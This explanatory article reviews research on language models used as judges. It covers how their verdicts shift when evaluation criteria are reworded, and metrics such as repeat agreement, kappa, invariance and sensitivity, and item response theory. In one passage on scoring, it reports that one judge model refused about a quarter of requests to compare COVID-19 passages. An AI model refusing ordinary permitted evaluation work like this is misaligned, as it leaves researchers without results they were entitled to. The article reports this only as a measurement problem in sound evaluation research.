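# Specifying evaluation criteria to language models as constraints that do not depend on the prompt

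## Language models as evaluators, and what prompt independence would mean

Researchers and companies use language models to evaluate more text and behaviour than human raters could handle. A model used this way, called a judge, takes an item (an answer, a pair of answers, or the record of what an AI agent did) and written criteria, and returns a verdict. These verdicts rank models on leaderboards, supply training data and flag unsafe behaviour, so it matters whether they depend only on the item and the standard being applied or also on how someone phrased the request.

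*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes a small case of the second kind. An agent refused a clearly illegal request. An LLM judge read the record alongside a safety policy and answered "unsafe", and three reruns of the identical prompt gave the same answer. The researchers then moved the policy's exception clause to the front without changing what the policy required. The judge answered "safe", although the exception was irrelevant to the episode.

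This kind of rewrite turns a clause such as "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" into a passage that first permits sharing with authorisation and then calls sharing without it a violation. Two colleagues drafting the same rule could easily produce one version each. In this case the agent had behaved properly, so the judge's verdict under the original wording appears to have been wrong even though it was the same on every rerun, and the rewording changed it to the right one.

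### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt usually has three parts: an instruction about what to decide and how to answer, the criteria, and the item. In the safety case, the criteria list six kinds of violation, including helping with illegal activity and sharing user data beyond what the user authorised. The item is the agent's record, and the instruction asks for a verdict with a short rationale in a fixed format. Weng and colleagues write this as v = J(π, τ), where π is the policy, τ the record and v either "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes v from the text of π, but its user wants a verdict that, for a given record, depends only on what π means.

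*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for the two main ways of using a language model as a judge. The model either scores one answer from 1 to 10 or compares two answers to the same question and returns A, B or a tie. Both prompts list the same factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and let the model decide how to weigh them.

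Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten models and 190 for twenty. Scoring needs only one call per answer, but it may miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than comparison results when the judge model changes. Scoring answers one at a time does avoid errors caused by the order in which a comparison presents them.

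Older automatic metrics kept their standard in code. ROUGE, for example, measures how far a text overlaps with a reference text, and anyone who wants a different standard has to write a different formula. Language models let people change the standard by describing a new one in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues, whose judge looked mainly at helpfulness, expected others to cover honesty and harmlessness by modifying the default prompt. This convenience is why people usually put the criteria in the prompt. But the model then receives the standard in the same text as the role description, the formatting request and the item itself, with no firm boundary between the words that define the standard and those that only convey it.

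### Early history, 2022–2023

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labellers with a language model to judge which of two responses was less harmful. Their template contained a conversation, one written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and ended with the words "The answer is:". They used the probabilities the model gave to each letter as labels to train a second model, then used that model's scores to train the assistant. One of the principles asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

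The team wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which gave notably more robust behaviour than using a single principle throughout. This is an early sign that a single written principle was an unreliable standard. It is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone, because the observation was qualitative and the principles differed in content as well as phrasing.

Two influential attempts to validate judges against people appeared the next year. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, then their strongest judge, agreed with the raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

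*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score text. The prompt contained a description of the task, a definition of the quality to score, such as coherence, and a list of evaluation steps that the model had generated from the first two. Raw scores from 1 to 5 were crude because one digit often dominated and the model returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. G-EVAL therefore weighted each possible score by its probability and added the results, score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities, so they were estimated by running each prompt 20 times. On news summaries, the weighted scores had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The best earlier metric in the comparison reached 0.474.

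### What average agreement leaves out

The 85% agreement figure for MT-Bench leaves out more than a third of the judge–rater comparisons, including all ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When these cases are included and counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with the raters on the first part of the questions falls to 66%, compared with 63% among the raters themselves. Guessing would score 33% on this measure and 50% on the one that excludes ties. On both measures, GPT-4 agrees with the raters about as often as they agree with each other.

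Average agreement also depends on how many easy items a benchmark contains. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs in which one model was much stronger. Agreement among human raters also varies between benchmarks. In the three that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, the share of items with low human consensus ranges from 3% to 50%.

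Agreement with human labels only loosely limits how often two prompts can produce different answers. Suppose an evaluator matches the human label on 85 of 100 yes/no items under each prompt. If the mismatches fall on different items, the two prompts produce opposite answers on 30 items.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this sort of cancelling without changing the prompt. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to the same 500 questions, and ran the same set-up three times. The total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet on average 21.2% of the questions changed their outcome (win, tie or loss) between runs. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, but not for someone who uses each verdict as a training label or a safety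 flag, because when two runs disagree about an item, at least one of them is wrong.

### Repeated runs, temperature and kappa

Yorke ran her judge at temperature zero, which many users assume guarantees identical output. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the chance of picking that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

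Language models used as judges often give different verdicts when the same test is repeated, even with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each under these conditions on one cloud platform. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari hypothesises that the causes lie in the servers, but did not isolate them. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on what else the server is processing. Some models also route text through different internal parts depending on neighbouring requests.

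A tiny numerical difference should change the outcome only where the decision was close, and Yorke's data fit this. Items that another run had scored as an exact tie changed outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for items with a wide margin. The overall ranking is also mostly stable. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the same models at the top in all ten runs.

Raising the temperature adds much more noise. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) repeated fixed prompts five times and found agreement of 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at temperature 0.7.

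Those two numbers are kappas. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and is defined as κ = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Suppose a judge answers "safe" for 90% of records in each of two runs, and the runs match on 91% of records. Two unrelated runs with the same 90% rate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of records, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. If the judge had split its answers evenly, the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82. Subasic and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two runs. In their tests, yes/no questions gave identical verdicts across rewordings more often than rating scales did, but had the lower kappa.

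Rerunning a judge on the same prompt reveals only chance variation between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this variation from systematic bias, dependence on the prompt and temperature, and the choice of judge model. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts on every rerun, so reruns don't reveal its bias. A noisy judge changes some verdicts after any rewording simply because it ran again, so a fair measure of prompt dependence has to subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun.

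### Axioms, invariants and procedures

An axiom restricts how a judge's verdicts may relate to one another. The standard example is that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) expresses a comparison as a number a(A₁, A₂) between −1 and 1, positive when the judge prefers the first text, and requires that a(A₁, A₃) > 0 whenever a(A₁, A₂) > 0 and a(A₂, A₃) ≥ 0. Checking this requires no human labels. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity, generally more often when the competing models were close in quality. Passing the check shows little about the quality of a judge's verdicts, though, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would also pass.

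An invariant is a requirement that a particular change not affect the verdict. For example, swapping the order of two answers must not change the winner, or in the same notation, a(A, B) = −a(B, A). Zheng and colleagues' prompt told the judge to ensure that the order "does not influence your decision". In a test that used deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 still gave consistent results for only 65% of pairs. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever answer came first and each time justified the choice by claiming that answer was more detailed.

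Writing an invariant into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Zheng and colleagues enforced order invariance outside the prompt by running the judge with the answers in both orders and declaring a win only when the same answer won both times. Verdicts should also stay the same when a criterion is reworded. For example, Subasic and colleagues asked one judge "Is the response understandable?" and then whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend".

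A procedure fixes the steps that lead from criteria to verdict. Instead of asking for a score from 0 to 8 for a summary, a designer can write eight yes/no questions (does it name the main event? does every figure match the article?) and have an ordinary program count the yeses. The program counts the same way however the prompt is phrased, though the phrasing may still change each answer. Liu and colleagues' evaluation steps fix only part of the procedure, since the last step asks the model to assign a score from 1 to 5 based on the criteria and so leaves the model to decide how its reading becomes a number.

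### Two demands in one phrase

A prompt-independent judge should give verdicts that depend on the content of its criteria (sensitivity) but not on their wording (invariance). Independence from the whole prompt would be undesirable, because the prompt contains the criteria. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a judge that labels every record "unsafe" is perfectly invariant but useless, because its verdicts don't depend on the criteria at all.

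Weng and colleagues therefore pair rewrites that preserve a policy with rewrites that relax it. Under their strict policy, any sharing of user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient or that the disclosure causes significant harm. If an agent passes a customer's address to a courier nobody had discussed, the verdict should differ between the two policies.

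Rewordings that change what a criterion means can look similar to ones that don't. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" keeps the force of a rule, while replacing it with "should avoid" weakens it. Counting changed words won't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide what the criteria mean before judging whether a changed verdict is an error.

A judge can follow its policy consistently and still disagree with people. ASSEBench, one of the collections of agent records that Weng and colleagues used, has a strict and a lenient human label for each record, and a judge that follows a strict policy will disagree with the lenient labels wherever the two differ. Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% when the order of the answers was swapped. But they kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because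 of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

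## How prompt independence is measured

The simplest test is to run a judge on the same items under two equivalent rewrites of its prompt and count how often the verdicts match. If they match on 85 of 100 items, agreement across rewrites is 0.85. The test needs no human labels, but it can't detect errors that the judge makes under both rewrites.

Some of the 15 mismatches might have appeared even if the researcher had simply rerun the old prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allow for this by also running an unchanged prompt twice and subtracting one agreement rate from the other. Written so that a loss of agreement comes out positive, their measure is

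cost of rewording = repeat agreement − agreement across rewrites.

If the judge above matches itself on 95 of 100 items when the prompt stays the same, rewording costs 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10.

This subtraction can reverse a comparison between judges. When Weng and colleagues reworded their safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4%. When nothing was reworded, GPT-5.4-mini still changed 6.8% of its verdicts and Haiku changed 0.7%. After subtraction, rewording accounts for 1.1 percentage points of GPT-5.4-mini's changes and 3.6 of Haiku's.

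### What the subtraction estimates

Take a single item, and let p_k be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under the first wording and q_k the probability under the second. Two runs of the first wording match with probability Σp_k², two runs of the second with probability Σq_k², and one run of each with probability Σp_k q_k. Averaging the two repeat rates and subtracting the third gives

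½Σp_k² + ½Σq_k² − Σp_k q_k = ½Σ(p_k − q_k)².

The effect of rewording is the average of this quantity over all items. Because it is a sum of squares, the true effect is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the two wordings produce different probabilities on any item. Whether a statistical test finds an effect above zero therefore depends mostly on how many items the researchers ran. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead test whether the effect exceeds 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

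The formula assumes that researchers rerun both wordings. Weng and colleagues rerun only the original, so their estimate can fall below zero if the reworded prompt produces more consistent verdicts than the original. Their estimate for GPT-5.6-sol was −0.8 percentage points, which could reflect this difference in consistency or sampling error.

Squaring also makes the measure less sensitive to changes in noisy judges. For a yes/no verdict, a shift of d in the probability of "safe" lowers the score by d². A judge that goes from always answering "safe" to never answering it loses 1, the maximum, while one that goes from answering "safe" 60% of the time to 40% loses only 0.04, even though its most common verdict has flipped.

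### When a small cost means little

A judge's agreement may drop only slightly when the prompt is reworded because that agreement was already low. Suppose judge A has repeat agreement of 0.95 and agreement across rewrites of 0.85, a drop of 0.10, while judge B has 0.70 and 0.68, a drop of only 0.02. B looks steadier, but it gives different verdicts on 30% of items even when the prompt is unchanged, and it agrees across rewrites less often than A does. In the extreme case, a judge that chooses at random, with equal probability, between "safe" and "unsafe" scores 0.50 on both measures, a drop of zero.

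Researchers should therefore report repeat agreement alongside the measured wording effect, and should not interpret that effect when repeat agreement is below a minimum set in advance. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a minimum of 0.90, which would let them interpret the effect for A but not for B. They adopted the rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and completely hid the wording effect.

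They also found a real case that resembles the invented one. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, first through direct requests and then inside agent software that sent the items in batches of fifty. The agent software lowered repeat agreement from 0.998 to 0.684 and agreement across rewrites from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two scores, which measures the effect of rewording, fell from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less dependable by both measures.

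The 0.90 rule introduces its own bias. The drop in agreement is measured from a judge's repeat agreement, so keeping only judges with high repeat agreement tends to select those whose agreement can fall further. On coherence ratings, the average drop is 0.181 among judges that pass the rule and 0.158 among all judges. Reporting both averages shows how much the rule affects the result.

Some replies contain no usable verdict, and how researchers count them can change the result more than the wording does. In Weng and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed output. Its excess flip rate is 7.6% if those replies are left out and 26.6% if each one counts as a flip. Bellibatlu and colleagues count malformed replies as disagreements but leave out refusals, because a judge that refused every request would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused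 about a quarter of requests to compare passages about COVID-19.

### Establishing that two wordings are equivalent

All these measures assume that a correct judge would give the same verdict under both wordings. If the correct verdicts differ, a judge that follows both wordings correctly will look unstable. An early version of JudgeSense had this fault. One of its prompts asked whether a response contained errors while others asked whether it was accurate, so a correct judge had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Every judge seemed to change its verdict at almost the same rate, which revealed the fault because it suggested a problem with the test rather than the judges.

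Simple checks of the prompts' form can catch this kind of mistake. The current version of JudgeSense checks that both prompts accept the same answers, give each answer the same meaning and name the same quality. These checks can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard for a particular judge, and Bellibatlu and colleagues treat that as an assumption.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and related texts tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The rewordings that Subasic and colleagues used had an average similarity of 0.93, well above 0.80, a common threshold for equivalence.

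A high similarity score is weak evidence that a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested production software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity drops below 0.60. The software missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly all of them, so a score that mostly tracks shared wording can rank the reversal as closer to the original. The software did especially badly on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities, both of which matter a great deal in a written policy.

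Frias worked alone with small sets of texts. Some other embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases when the amount of shared wording was held constant, but a good cut-off was hard to find. Across nine embedding set-ups and five cut-offs taken from existing software and vendor advice, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50.

Subasic and colleagues found almost no relation between how similar two prompts were and how much their verdicts agreed (a correlation of −0.11). They conclude that judges respond to surface features of the prompt. However, their similarity scores ranged only from about 0.92 to 0.95, which would make a relation hard to detect, and Frias's results suggest that such scores may not measure meaning closely enough to test this conclusion.

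Asking another model whether two texts mean the same thing is more direct, but models make mistakes here too. Frias tried an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.83 at separating faithful rewrites from altered ones in one set of texts and 0.53 in another (0.5 is chance). *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image-segmentation systems with adversarial rewordings, added a similarity filter because language models had accepted too many false paraphrases. At the chosen cut-off, about a third of the rewordings the filter accepted were still not paraphrases (precision 0.67).

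Unanimous approval by several models may also be weak evidence if the models don't work independently. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a unanimous result from their own model-based check because the models had consulted the program that generated the prompts instead of assessing the prompts.

Weng and colleagues used the strictest procedure of these studies. Three human annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points: how forceful the rule is, what it covers, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that none of the six points had changed. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

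Even so, readers who consider two wordings equivalent may not apply them identically. Subasic and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered human annotators' agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. Requiring that rewording have no effect may therefore be a stricter standard than people meet. Weng and colleagues concede that moving an exception to the front of a policy may change which obligation stands out, even when the policy's content is unchanged.

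Researchers can reduce the effect of imperfect equivalence in two ways. They can repeat the test on clear-cut items, since a slight shift in meaning should mostly affect borderline ones. Weng and colleagues did this with records that had received the same human label under a strict and a lenient standard, and all four of their main judges still changed their verdicts significantly more often than reruns alone would explain. Researchers can also tighten the equivalence check and see whether the result still holds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of reworded test questions, combined human annotation of about 1,250 pairs with model checks and entailment filtering, and its conclusions held as the filters became stricter.

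### Why invariance is not enough

Rewording the prompt has zero measured effect on a judge that always answers "safe". Counting how often a judge gives each verdict would expose this. Bellibatlu and colleagues made that count for 25 judges and found that none came close to always giving the same answer. But a judge that always picks the longer of two answers would pass both the count and the rewording test, so catching it also requires a test of sensitivity.

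Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore describe a judge by two numbers. If x is an item, J(x) the judge's verdict and T(x) the item after an edit, then

S = the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), for edits that preserve the correct verdict;

R = the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), for edits that change the correct verdict.

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. The "always safe" judge has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that switches its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

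In principle, a judge could have any combination of S, the probability that it keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and R, the probability that it switches its verdict after a meaningful one, because no edit belongs to both groups. A high S therefore doesn't guarantee a high or low R. The two may still be correlated among real judges, but only measurement can show whether they are.

Averaging S and R into a single score can give a useless judge a passing score. With equal weights, a judge that never switches and a judge that always switches both score 0.5. If invariance counts for 80% of the score, the judge that never switches gets 0.8 without reading anything. The harmonic mean, 2SR/(S + R), avoids this problem because it gives both judges zero. It is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that the same objection applies to every combined score that never falls when S or R rises.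 However, the harmonic mean still doesn't show which of the two properties a mediocre judge lacks.

A judge that changes its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit has S + R = 1, so a judge's sensitivity is useful only to the extent that R exceeds 1 − S. Both values also depend on how large a change in the judge's score must be to count as a change of verdict. Requiring a larger change raises S and lowers R, so R is comparable between judges only when their S values are similar.

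### How often judges notice a meaningful edit

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven judges across four domains. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Two kinds of edits made the claims overreach. Scope edits extended what a claim covers, for example from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits made it more certain, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". A third kind changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses.

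One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third supplied the judges. People decided which edits should change the verdict, because using a model for that step would only have tested whether models agree. Three annotators independently compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, and marked which, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs.

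The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict. Only 96 of the 190 harmless edits entered the test, mainly because the researchers dropped two types that lengthened the sentence. Annotators often disagreed about whether the added detail changed the claim, and agreement on both types fell below the 75% minimum the team had set beforehand.

The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which the judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits. The table gives the results and the share of items that received the same grade when the judge ran again.

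| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength | Same grade on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
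| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it (sensitivity). An invariance test alone would have ranked Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7-Flash joint first, but they have the two lowest sensitivities.

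Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity even though it gave the same grade on only 41% of reruns. Noise can't explain most of that sensitivity, because harmless edits changed its verdict only 8.3% of the time, and that figure already includes noise. Its grades changed often, but rarely by enough to cross the cut-off and change the verdict.

Judges noticed edits of scope more often (0.383) than edits of strength (0.262). The difference is 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges noticed scope edits more often, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Edit size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both kinds of edit changed sentence length by about 5%.

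Scope and strength may not be the best way to divide the edits. Judges caught 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers ("some" to "all") and only 21.0% of deleted hedges, which fits the division. But they caught 37.9% of deleted conditions, a strength edit, which is a higher rate than for two of the four kinds of scope edit. A post hoc grouping by the type of word changed explained 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original grouping.

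All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the figures may understate what stronger models can do. Chen and colleagues predict that combining several judges or repeated runs would raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this.

Their experiment edits the item and keeps the criteria fixed, so R measures only whether a judge detects a change in the claim. A judge could ignore the written criteria, apply its own standard for overclaiming and still score well on both numbers. Testing independence from the prompt requires making the same two kinds of edit to the criteria, as Weng and colleagues do with their safety policy.

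### Item response theory

Exam designers face a similar problem when a student gets a low mark, because the student may be weak or the questions may be hard. Item response theory estimates the student's ability and the questions' difficulty from the pattern of answers across many students and questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models used as judges. The texts being scored take the place of students, and differently worded prompts take the place of exam questions.

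Their model gives each text j one quality value θ_j, which all wordings share. Each wording p has its own thresholds β_pk and its own sharpness α_p. The probability that text j receives a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))).

When a text's quality equals the threshold, this probability is 0.5. If the quality is 1 above the threshold and α is 2, the probability is 0.88. A harsher wording that raises the threshold by 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.73, and a vaguer wording that instead reduces α to 0.5 lowers it to 0.62. The model can separate wordings that make a judge stricter from wordings that make it less precise, while a simple agreement rate counts both as mismatches.

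Choi and colleagues ran each judge with an original prompt and three variants containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated two measures:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each wording, they group the texts by the score they received and average the variance of θ within the groups. The measure is the standard deviation of that average across the wordings, divided by its mean. They accept values up to 0.10.
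- **Marginal reliability.** This is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ²), where θ̂ is a text's estimated quality and σ² the uncertainty of that estimate. They accept values of at least 0.70.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every quality tested. When they judged images, their reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but their prompt consistency scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, which suggests the prompt's wording was the problem. When they judged whether a dialogue response was understandable, their reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53, so rewriting the prompt more carefully may not be enough. GPT-4o easily met both standards on the relevance of summaries, with a prompt consistency of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92.

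The quality value θ reflects only what a judge's scores have in common across wordings. If a judge always rewards length, θ will largely measure length, and reliability may still be high. The method also compares one version of each of four prompts rather than reruns of a single prompt, so unlike repeat agreement, it doesn't isolate chance variation.

The prompt-consistency measure can also miss a large effect of wording. Suppose one wording yields scores from 2 to 5 and another lowers every score by one point. The same texts remain grouped together, so the variance within each group is unchanged and the measured consistency is perfect, even though every score has changed. The shift would appear in the thresholds β and in the plain agreement rate, which would be zero.

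## What happens when the instruction is reworded

Rewording a judge's instruction usually changes some verdicts, even if the new wording means the same thing. The best-controlled evidence comes from the current version of JudgeSense, in which Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge evaluated each item twice under each of two wordings.

The rewordings are slight. One instruction reads "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another reads "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)". The other three tasks are to decide whether a statement is true, which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19, and which of two answers is better.

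| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Cost of rewording | Above 0.02 with judges grouped by company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

A new wording changed about 18 more ratings per hundred than a rerun did (a difference of 0.181). The averages leave out judges whose repeat agreement was below 0.90 and two judges that completed too few preference items.

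All four averages exceed 0.02, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful, but the 25 judges aren't independent. Seven come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so they may share a weakness too. Grouping the judges by company makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Coherence and factuality are still significantly above 0.02. Preference narrowly misses significance, with its p-value rising from 0.042 to 0.083 after correction for testing four tasks, and relevance is far from significant.

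Rewording affects coherence ratings the most, largely because they use a five-point scale. A judge close to the line between 3 and 4 may switch after any rewording, but a judge that becomes slightly less confident in a "yes" still answers "yes". Most of the changes in coherence ratings were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect of rewording fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still about a third higher than for factuality, though a different dividing line would have given a different figure.

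The small effects of rewording on two-way choices are somewhat suspect for the same reason. A judge's confidence may have shifted without changing its verdict. On relevance, 13 of the 24 judges also scored too few items for the test to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they showed, so a small effect there is weak evidence that a judge is stable.

Judges vary widely in how far their self-agreement drops when the instruction is reworded rather than repeated exactly. On coherence, the drop was 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.298 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.062 for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop was smaller partly because its repeat agreement was lower (0.902), but it also agreed with itself across wordings more often than the older model did, 84% of the time against 69%. Newer models aren't always steadier, since the fairly recent Llama 4 Scout was the least stable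 of the 16 judges with usable results on every task. Size doesn't reliably predict stability either. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had drops of 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and the largest model had the biggest drop on relevance.

### The first version of JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of JudgeSense after review. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality instruction also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", the fault described in the previous section.

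An earlier version of the study tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. It reached that conclusion because the three models behaved alike. With 25 judges, the gap between the most and least sensitive judge on coherence is 0.270, wider than the typical judge's gap between its best and worst tasks (0.146). The team has retracted the earlier conclusion.

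Drafts of the rebuilt version had new faults, which the team found before release by working out how a program with no understanding of the items would score. In one draft, the pair of wordings attached to an item revealed the correct answer. In another, the same answer counted as better in one comparison and worse in a different one. In the released version, always choosing "A" scores 50% on both pairwise tasks, and choosing the longer text scores 48% on relevance and 51% on preference.

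The test is limited to English prompts and includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies. It also assumes that the instructions are equivalent. This is a minor worry for coherence, because all five instructions name the same quality, use the same scale and describe its ends in the same words. A shift in meaning is therefore unlikely to explain the largest effect in the study.

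### Freer rewordings

Subasic and colleagues at the freelancing platform Upwork tested longer prompts with more varied rewordings. They paired 12 datasets with six families of evaluation prompts to get 33 tasks. They ran each task on five models with five wordings (the original and four that Claude 3 Opus wrote), for 825 conditions.

The researchers compared the results with their rerun kappa of 0.89 and with a human baseline kappa of 0.80. Ten annotators produced the human baseline by rating 650 examples using the same reworded instructions, with at least three annotators per example. Two other agreement measures on the same ratings gave 0.71 and 0.63, so the researchers chose the most demanding of the three. But the human figure includes disagreement between people as well as the effect of wording, which makes the comparison easier for a single judge.

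The study's headline result is a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but its main table gives an average of 0.40 across wordings. Subasic and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that 0.24 combines disagreement between wordings with disagreement between the five models. The researchers describe the low agreement in the accompanying chart as "both across models and prompts", and 0.24 is lower than the average for any single task in the table. The 0.89 comes from individual models rerunning an unchanged prompt, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 0.89 to 0.40, which is still large and leaves agreement well below all three human figures.

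### Were the wordings equivalent?

Part of that drop may come from judges responding correctly to a change in meaning. For example, the study's questions quoted earlier ask whether a response is "understandable" and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". If someone asks when a shop closes and is told "It isn't the case that it fails to remain open until six", a patient reader can understand the answer, but it's neither clear nor easy to comprehend. A judge that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has followed both instructions.

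Subasic and colleagues note that the meaning might shift because the longer phrase "subtly raises evaluation thresholds". The full prompts reduce this problem by telling the judge to answer "yes" if the response is understandable, even where the question says "clear and easy to comprehend". But the prompt still contains both phrases, and a judge could reasonably give weight to either.

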